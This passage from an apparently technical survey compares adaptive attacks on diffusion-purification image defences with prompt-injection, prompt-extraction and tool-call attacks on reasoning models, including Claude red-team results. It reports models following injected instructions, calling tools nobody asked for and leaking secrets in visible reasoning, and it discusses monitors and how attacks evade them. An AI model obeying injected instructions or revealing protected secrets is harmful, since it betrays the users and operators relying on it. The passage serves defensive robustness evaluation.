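AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, so it would have missed much of the defence's weakness. BPDA was weaker still, leaving 81.45%. The opposite happened with the Hyperprior codec, where BPDA succeeded and the true gradient failed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation by showing that blurring and JPEG return nearly the picture they receive, as BPDA's simplest stand-in assumes, while diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean pictures. An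 attacker therefore can't tell from the general type of defence which gradient will work best, and has to compare several.

GDMP guides the denoising so that the cleaned picture stays close to the input, a plausible improvement that can help the attacker. Guidance seemed to make little difference under BPDA, but under Lee and Kim's attack it lowered accuracy from 38.44% without guidance to 24.06% with the usual kind and 6.88% with another kind. That other kind also gave the best accuracy on unaltered pictures. Keeping more of the input probably also preserves more of the perturbation.

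Li and colleagues then removed the surrogate's approximation by using gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the rest when the attacker needs them. This takes more computation but gives the full gradient of the actual defence. For a larger classifier with DiffPure, Lee and Kim had measured 51.13% accuracy, and Li and colleagues measured 45.83%.

The attack used 200 steps per picture, with 20 runs of a 100-step purifier at each step, or about 400,000 gradients through the diffusion network. It reduced accuracy to 45.83%. Doubling the number of runs gave 45.64% and doubling the attack steps gave 46.16%, both within the measurement error, so this attack had levelled off. The 45.83% is still only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, but it is far above that of an ordinary classifier, so diffusion purification probably provides some protection.

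### Whether more steps or repeated cleaning helped

A defender can increase DiffPure's computation in several ways. Li and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps while keeping the amount of noise fixed. They compared DDPM, which adds fresh noise during denoising, with DDIM, which does not.

| Denoising steps | DDPM, under attack | DDIM, under attack | DDPM, unaltered pictures | DDIM, unaltered pictures |
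|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reported | 41.41% | 17.58% | 91.80% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 42.16% | 68.75% | 92.38% |
| 10 | 41.02% | 41.02% | 84.77% | 92.18% |
| 100 | 45.83% | 41.21% | 90.49% | 93.50% |

Taking a hundred times as many steps with DDIM made no measurable difference to robust accuracy. More steps did help with DDPM, but mainly because the purifier damaged pictures less. Going from 10 steps to 100 raised accuracy by 5.7 points on unaltered pictures and by 4.8 points under attack. At 100 steps, robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher with DDPM than with DDIM. The fresh noise that DDPM adds might provide real protection, or it might only make the attack harder to optimise.

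Lee and Kim also tried purifying each picture several times. Robust accuracy rose with the number of rounds, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell. The most effective attack on three rounds of purification computed its gradient through only two of them, and the most effective attack on five rounds used three. As with repeated JPEG compression, a gradient computed through the whole defence guided the attack poorly, so part of the measured gain could be due to gradient masking.

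Lee and Kim's improved defence uses eight rounds, with less noise in the early ones, and repeats the procedure ten times. On CIFAR-10 this takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion network, while DiffPure takes 100. Measured accuracy rose from 46.84% to 55.82% with the smaller classifier and from 51.13% to 56.88% with the larger one. Both results were still below those of adversarially trained networks of the same size. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested the new defence only with the attack that had broken the old one. The full defence was also too large to compute its gradient directly, so its measured accuracy is a looser upper bound than DiffPure's.

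Running the same purification 40 times at a higher noise level and taking a vote raised accuracy on unaltered images by 8.17 points, because the vote corrected chance mistakes. Accuracy on attacked images stayed about the same.

Purification did not complement robust training either. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of two adversarially trained networks. The first network's robust accuracy fell from 55.32% to 54.02% with the usual amount of noise, and to 51.52% with more. The second's fell from 69.03% to 58.24% and 52.97%, respectively. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped, but their attack used the adjoint gradient.

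Li and colleagues instead improved the purifier by changing its training. Their ADBM learns to turn noisy adversarial pictures into clean ones, whereas DiffPure uses a model trained only on natural pictures. They report an average gain of 4.4 points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10, so part of the progress in purification comes from training on attacks.

### The cost of finding out

Räber and colleagues attacked a shortened version of Lee and Kim's defence on ImageNet. Their first attempt used a learned stand-in, as their successful attack on Hyperprior had. After about 2,000 GPU hours, accuracy under this attack was 69.0% at 8/255, compared with 68.0% on the same pictures unaltered. They suggest the stand-in failed because the diffusion model can turn one picture into many visibly different ones.

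They then attacked the defence directly with averaged gradients, after reducing it to nine diffusion steps to make this possible. Attacking 64 pictures for 100 PGD steps still took two A100 GPUs two days. At that rate, one GPU would need about two months for 1,000 pictures and more than eight years for the full ImageNet test they used for most other defences. Lee and Kim's full ImageNet setting uses 620 denoising steps in each of ten runs, so a comparable attack on it would take far longer.

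The defence had initially classified all 64 pictures correctly. Its accuracy on them averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, with a low of 21.9%. The average corresponds to about 19.9% overall once the pictures it gets wrong without any attack are included. The most robust static classifier in the same study kept 51.10% at that budget, although only against ten PGD steps. The shortened defence was weaker than the original, so these figures don't measure the full version's robustness.

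### Purifiers since 2025

Many later evaluations follow the advice to take gradients through the purifier. *NADD* (2026) warns that the adjoint method can overstate robustness, and averages 20 runs in its own adaptive attacks. To limit computation, it tests only 512 images, as did Lee and Kim, and Li and colleagues. When accuracy is near 50%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so small differences between purifiers may not be real.

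*FlowPure* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with a continuous normalising flow, another kind of generator. The study used DiffHammer, a newer attack, with exact gradients of a surrogate process. Robust accuracy fell to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100, and the study found no purifier effective against an attacker with full access. FlowPure's deterministic versions were affected most, possibly because they had no noise to disturb the attacker's gradient.

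Other designers still report robustness against approximate gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a deterministic purifier with 69.08% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA, compared with 39.16% for an earlier method. The test sensibly fixes the random numbers. But DiffPure also kept over 80% accuracy under BPDA, so establishing PurSAMERE's robustness would require testing it against an attack with a better gradient.

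The problem is even clearer in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, a 2025 study that adds a blurring step whose code prevents gradients from reaching the attacker. The study credits this with a large increase in robust accuracy. An attacker with full access could rewrite the step to let gradients through without changing its output. This would remove the protection that comes from blocking gradients and leave whatever protection the blurring provides.

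An attack can miss adversarial examples even when it uses exact gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion purifiers on web-shop pages that AI agents read before making decisions, and takes the gradient through every denoising step. Continuing the attack on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. In a separate check on ten pages, the two purifiers kept 30% and 35% accuracy at a budget of 128/255. That budget lets an attacker turn any picture grey, which should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Unless guessing would be right about a third of the time, the attack was still missing adversarial examples.

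### How to score a defence that can change its answer

A random purifier may classify the same altered picture correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Suppose it fails on 10% of runs. A single test is correct 90% of the time, but an attacker who can submit the picture repeatedly needs only one failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^k,$$

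where $q$ is the chance of failure on one run. For $q = 0.1$ and ten tries, this is 65%.

Evaluators disagree about which figure to report. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing each picture once underestimates the risk from repeated submission. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that diffusion purification appears strong because evaluations use inaccurate gradients and single tests. They say the defence "collapses" when the evaluation allows for randomness and resubmission.

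The right score depends on whether an attacker can try again. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter can retry after each rejection, so it may be enough for the filter to fail once in ten tries. If the attacker gets only one chance, the single-run score is appropriate. Neither score is sufficient alone. For example, one defence might fail on 10% of runs for every picture, while another always fails on the same 10% of pictures. Both have 90% accuracy on a single run, but after ten tries the first has 35% and the second still has 90%.

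Counting a picture as a failure if any try misclassifies it can also attribute ordinary mistakes to the attack. DiffPure mislabels about one unaltered CIFAR-10 picture in ten, and some of these mistakes depend on the noise. Under Räber and colleagues' attack, accuracy averaged 28.1% late in the attack, but counting any failure lowered it to 14.1%, the share of pictures classified correctly at all 100 steps. Evaluators who report repeated tries should therefore give unaltered pictures the same number of tries and compare the results.

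Majority voting can solve the problem of resubmission if the correct label wins on most runs. With a 10% failure rate, a vote over 11 independent runs fails about 0.03% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts against that vote succeeds about 0.3% of the time. Voting helps the attacker, however, when the attack makes most runs fail. If 60% of runs give the same wrong label, an 11-run vote is wrong about 75% of the time, and a 101-run vote is wrong about 98% of the time.

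This explains why using 40 runs improved Lee and Kim's accuracy on unaltered pictures but not their robust accuracy. Their attack already averaged over many runs, which favours perturbations that fool the purifier most of the time, and more votes cannot correct those. Wang and colleagues point out that such averaging can also weaken an attack, because gradients from different runs may conflict. DiffHammer concentrates on the runs that are easier to fool. This helps an attacker who needs only one success, but defeating a majority vote still requires fooling most of the runs.

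Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives an $\ell_2$ radius within which no perturbation can change the majority vote. It allows the base classifier to be random, so it also applies to DiffPure if the defender repeats the whole process with fresh noise and takes a majority vote. With the standard noise schedule, DiffPure's usual 100 time steps correspond to σ of about 0.17. Even if all 100,000 runs agreed, the certified radius would be about 0.65, while an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74. Voting can therefore guarantee DiffPure's answer against small perturbations, but its robustness at the 8/255 budget used in the DiffPure paper still has to be estimated by running attacks.

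## Whether reasoning models keep their gains against attackers who adapt

Several diffusion purifiers lost more than a third of their measured robustness when attackers found better gradients. Like a purifier, a reasoning model runs a long, random computation between the input and the answer, and an attacker has to search through all of it. Zaremba and colleagues found that most attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. Perhaps fewer inputs can mislead a model that reasons for longer, or perhaps just as many can and the attacks failed to find them.

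### More robust, or harder to search

Their white-box attack is the closest to the attacks on image classifiers, because it uses the model's gradients. The attacker wants to raise the probability of a wrong answer $y$ to an input $x$. The model reaches its answer through a chain of reasoning $r$, so that probability is a sum over every chain the model might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid r, x).$$

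Nobody can calculate this sum, because even two plausible choices at each of 1,000 tokens would give about $10^{301}$ chains. Zaremba and colleagues instead sampled some chains in advance and optimised the attack against those. They then tested the attack on new problems, for which the model generated new chains.

This procedure may get weaker as reasoning gets longer, because a longer chain has more chances to depart from the ones the attacker sampled. The measured success rate would then fall even if other inputs could mislead the model along most chains. But longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to recall the rule and correct itself, which would make such inputs rarer. Either effect could explain the falling success rates. The researchers had a similar doubt about the version that limits the size of the embeddings.

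Some of their results suggest that the robustness is real. The attack tended to do best when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. Hard problems usually need longer reasoning chains, so if length alone made the search fail, the attacker should have done worst on them. Human attackers also needed more attempts at the highest level of reasoning than at the lowest, which gradient masking can't explain because people don't use gradients. But the attack succeeded almost every time when the embeddings had no size limit, so misleading inputs do exist, at least outside the range that text can produce.

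A useful test would be to optimise an attack on short reasoning chains and try it on a model that reasons at length. If it beat an attack optimised on long chains, the long-chain optimisation must have gone wrong. Räber and colleagues found this kind of failure with repeated JPEG compression, where a gradient through one round worked far better than a gradient through all fifty. Evaluators could also let the attacker sample more chains as the reasoning gets longer.

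### Longer reasoning in open models

In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested twelve open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models came from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families, and other researchers had retrained some of them for safety. Wu and colleagues controlled the length of the reasoning with a method called budget forcing. When a model reached its token limit, they ended its reasoning and made it answer. If it was about to stop before the limit, they added "Wait" to make it continue. The limits ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

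They scored the models in two ways. For hidden reasoning, they counted only the final answer. For exposed reasoning, they checked whether the chain contained the forbidden material, whatever the final answer was. The table shows approximate changes in robustness between the shortest and longest limits.

| Task | Test prompts | A model is robust if it | Hidden reasoning | Exposed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
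| Prompt injection | 500 | ignores an unrelated instruction in the data | QwQ-32B: 35% → 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: 90% → below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | 570 | keeps a passcode secret | QwQ-32B: 60% → 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: falls by about 60% |
| Harmful requests | 450 | refuses | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | falls by 20% to 40% |

The hidden results support both Zaremba and colleagues' main finding and its limits, using different models and a published method. For prompt injection, the researchers told the models to follow only the instructions in a marked task block, and attribute the improvement mainly to this rule. The extraction prompts contained a similar rule about keeping secrets. In both tasks, longer reasoning helped a model apply an instruction it already had.

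Wu and colleagues suggest that there was no gain on harmful requests because it's often unclear what counts as harmful. The difference in prompts could also explain this, since they added no rule to the harmful requests. Adding OpenAI-style written policies to those prompts would show whether the ambiguity or the missing rule was responsible.

These experiments didn't test an attacker who adapts. The prompts came from existing collections, and the researchers say they used straightforward attacks. A gain of 40 points against fixed prompts could be much smaller against someone who studies how the model fails and tries again.

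### When the reasoning counts as output

The researchers explain the reversal with a short probability argument. Suppose each token of reasoning has at least a probability $p$ of containing something forbidden, given everything before it. The chance that a chain of $L$ tokens contains at least one such token is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000 (an invented figure), the probability that the secret appears is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Adding text can't remove a secret already written, so it can't lower this probability.

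The argument is sound, but it follows from how they scored exposed reasoning. In one prompt-injection example, the task is to explain a financial law, and the data also contain a question about what books are made of. A model's reasoning chain might include the answer, "paper", and a reminder to ignore the question before the model explains the law correctly. The final answer would pass, but the chain would fail because it contains "paper". The OpenAI model's chain, which included 42 as a possible answer before the correct product of 66 × 53, would fail in the same way.

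Wu and colleagues acknowledge that how much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who injects instructions usually wants to change the model's answer or action, so a mention of those instructions in the reasoning does little harm. But visible reasoning can reveal a passcode, or the information sought by a harmful request, even when the final answer withholds it. The reversal is therefore a serious problem for secrets and dangerous information, but a much smaller one for prompt injection, where the fall was steepest.

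The exposed results also don't show how much an attacker could learn by reading the reasoning, since the researchers changed what they scored but kept the same prompts. Visible reasoning could help an attacker who adapts, because it shows how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Testing this would require giving two equally skilled attackers the same number of attempts and letting only one read the reasoning.

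### When hiding the reasoning is not enough

Some models can use tools, such as a search engine or an email program, while reasoning. An unsafe action during reasoning takes effect before the model writes its answer, so hiding the reasoning from the attacker doesn't prevent the harm. Wu and colleagues simulated this with 750 prompts containing instructions to call a tool the user hadn't asked for. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the robustness of Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87%.

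The researchers call this a proof of concept. The models had no built-in ability to use tools during reasoning and were only told how to write a tool call. A model trained to use tools might do better or worse. At 100 tokens, a model also has little room to write any tool call, so the perfect score at that limit may be weak evidence of its judgement.

Attackers can sometimes make a model reveal hidden reasoning too. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants extracted reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That success rate, at least one in 800, is low but may be enough for an attacker who needs only one secret. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer chains of reasoning could increase this risk, though the competition didn't compare chains of different lengths.

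### Unusually short or long reasoning

An attacker may also make a model reason less, which removes some of the protection. Zaremba and colleagues say a defender can monitor how much a model reasons and flag responses that used unusually little reasoning. They found o1-preview much harder to attack this way than o1-mini. Most of their other attacks did not noticeably change how long the models reasoned, so less reasoning can't explain why those attacks worked.

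A monitor would need a baseline for how much reasoning is normal for each kind of task, because easy questions also get short chains of reasoning. A monitor that flagged only short chains would miss other attacks. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the longest reasoning than on responses of median length. Many of these long chains seemed stuck in unproductive loops.

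This doesn't contradict the finding that a higher reasoning setting helps. The defender chooses the setting, but the length of a particular chain also depends on the input. A confusing attack could lengthen the chain and worsen the answer without the length causing the mistake. Evaluators should therefore compare settings chosen in advance instead of sorting responses by length afterwards.

### Claude with thinking on and off

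Anthropic has tested several of its Claude models for resistance to prompt injection with and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason before it answers. The tests cover writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. Most of the coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results.

In the table, an attacker succeeds in a scenario if at least one attempt works. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario, and the browser attackers had ten. None of these runs used Anthropic's additional safeguards. The tests changed between models, so only results in the same row can be compared fairly.

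| Setting | Model | Scenarios lost, thinking on | Scenarios lost, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 57.5% | 95.0% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, first attacker | Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 85.7% |
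| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Browser | Opus 4.5 | 18.8% | 16.2% |
| Browser | Opus 4.6 | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 46.5% |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 8.5% | 11.6% |

The computer-use results for Opus 4.5 depended heavily on the attacker. In the system card released with the model, Anthropic reported that the Shade attacker succeeded in none of the scenarios with thinking on and in 28.6% with it off. Anthropic then commissioned a stronger version of Shade. The Opus 4.6 system card reports that this version succeeded against the same Opus 4.5 in 78.6% of scenarios with thinking on and 85.7% with it off.

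These percentages fit a test with 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for a later version. If this version also had 14, the stronger attacker succeeded in 11 with thinking on and 12 with it off. The apparent immunity had therefore come from a weak attacker, though thinking may still have helped, since single attempts worked 28.0% of the time with it and 35.4% without.

Results for later models are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attacks on the earlier Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with thinking on and 38 with it off, but in 81 of 129 browser scenarios with thinking on and 60 with it off. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. For Opus 5, the differences between thinking on and off are small enough to be noise.

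The type of attack may explain part of this pattern. For the Opus 5 card's coding test, Anthropic developed the Shade attacker against an earlier set of models, then used it on the newer ones. If it was developed mostly against models with thinking off, its attacks might suit that setting better. In the computer-use test, Anthropic optimised the attacker directly on the test scenarios. The browser attacks came from professional red-teamers, people hired to find weaknesses, and Anthropic placed those attacks in a curated set of environments. A fair comparison of thinking on and off would need attacks developed separately for each setting, with equal effort.

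In another exception, Opus 4.6 did worse with thinking on when Gray Swan tested it against a fixed collection of attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models. Given 100 attempts, an attacker succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic notes that thinking had helped earlier Claude models on this benchmark and that its other tests of Opus 4.6 didn't show the same reversal. Anthropic was still investigating the cause when it published the model's system card, but it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses, which limited what it could learn.

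### Separating reasoning from other safeguards

Anthropic reports results with its additional safeguards in separate columns, so readers can distinguish their effect from that of thinking. The safeguards include probes, which look for injected instructions in a tool's output before the model acts on it, and a classifier that can block a dangerous action. A setting called auto mode combines the two.

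In the browser test, auto mode reduced the number of scenarios Opus 4.8 lost to attackers from 81 to one with thinking on, and from 60 to one with it off. Opus 5 lost none in either case. The probes alone were less reliable. In computer use with thinking on, Opus 4.8 lost eight scenarios with probes and seven without them. With thinking off, it lost nine either way.

These safeguards also use computation on every input, so they count as test-time defences. Their success in the browser test supports adding specialised detectors, but it isn't evidence that letting one model think for longer would help. Red-teamers who developed attacks specifically against auto mode might also find weaknesses that this test missed.

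Changing the model often made more difference than switching thinking on. In the browser test without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking on, compared with 3.70% against Opus 5. Attempts succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and 0.93% of the time against the cheaper Sonnet 5. General ability therefore doesn't explain the ranking. Differences in training probably contributed, but the comparison can't show which ones.

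The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Gray Swan and several developers to build a newer benchmark. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition. With up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All the models used extended thinking, so the results don't show its effect. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and other companies' public services may have included safeguards that Anthropic had removed from its own models.

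### What carries over from image classifiers

A failed attack on a language model, as on an image classifier, gives only an upper bound on robustness. Attacks on Opus 4.5 at first succeeded in none of the computer-use scenarios and later in most of them, even though the model had not changed. Evaluators also need to state how many attempts an attacker gets. Against Opus 5 with thinking on, about 15 of 2,800 computer-use attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes came from one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked, so the overall average makes that scenario look much safer than it is.

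An attacker who controls a web page can replace every word of it, so no small perturbation budget $\epsilon$ separates permitted changes from forbidden ones. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee depends on a distance between inputs, so it can't cover all the messages an attacker might write. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly calls preventing prompt injection in general impossible, but reports clear progress in blocking it in specific cases.

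Evaluators also lose a check that they have with image classifiers. An attack that can change an image without limit must reduce a classifier to guessing, because it can erase the object. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. In the arithmetic task, however, the attacker can write anything inside the marked block and the correct answer is still the answer to the user's problem. A perfect model would resist every message, so a success rate of zero doesn't by itself reveal a broken attack. When the user needs information from the attacker's page, though, the model can't simply ignore the page, and a false statement may mislead it without giving any instruction.

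Finally, judging whether a reply breaks a policy can be much harder than labeling an image. People usually agree on an image's label, although some perturbations at 8/255 change the image so much that the label no longer holds. Zaremba and colleagues found that people and an automated grader agreed perfectly on whether a web page had made a model output a forbidden word, but people often disagreed about harmful content. Anthropic's browser tests avoid much of this difficulty by using a program to check whether the attack succeeded. Such tests give clearer evidence about reasoning and robustness, but they leave out the ambiguous requests on which longer reasoning has helped least.
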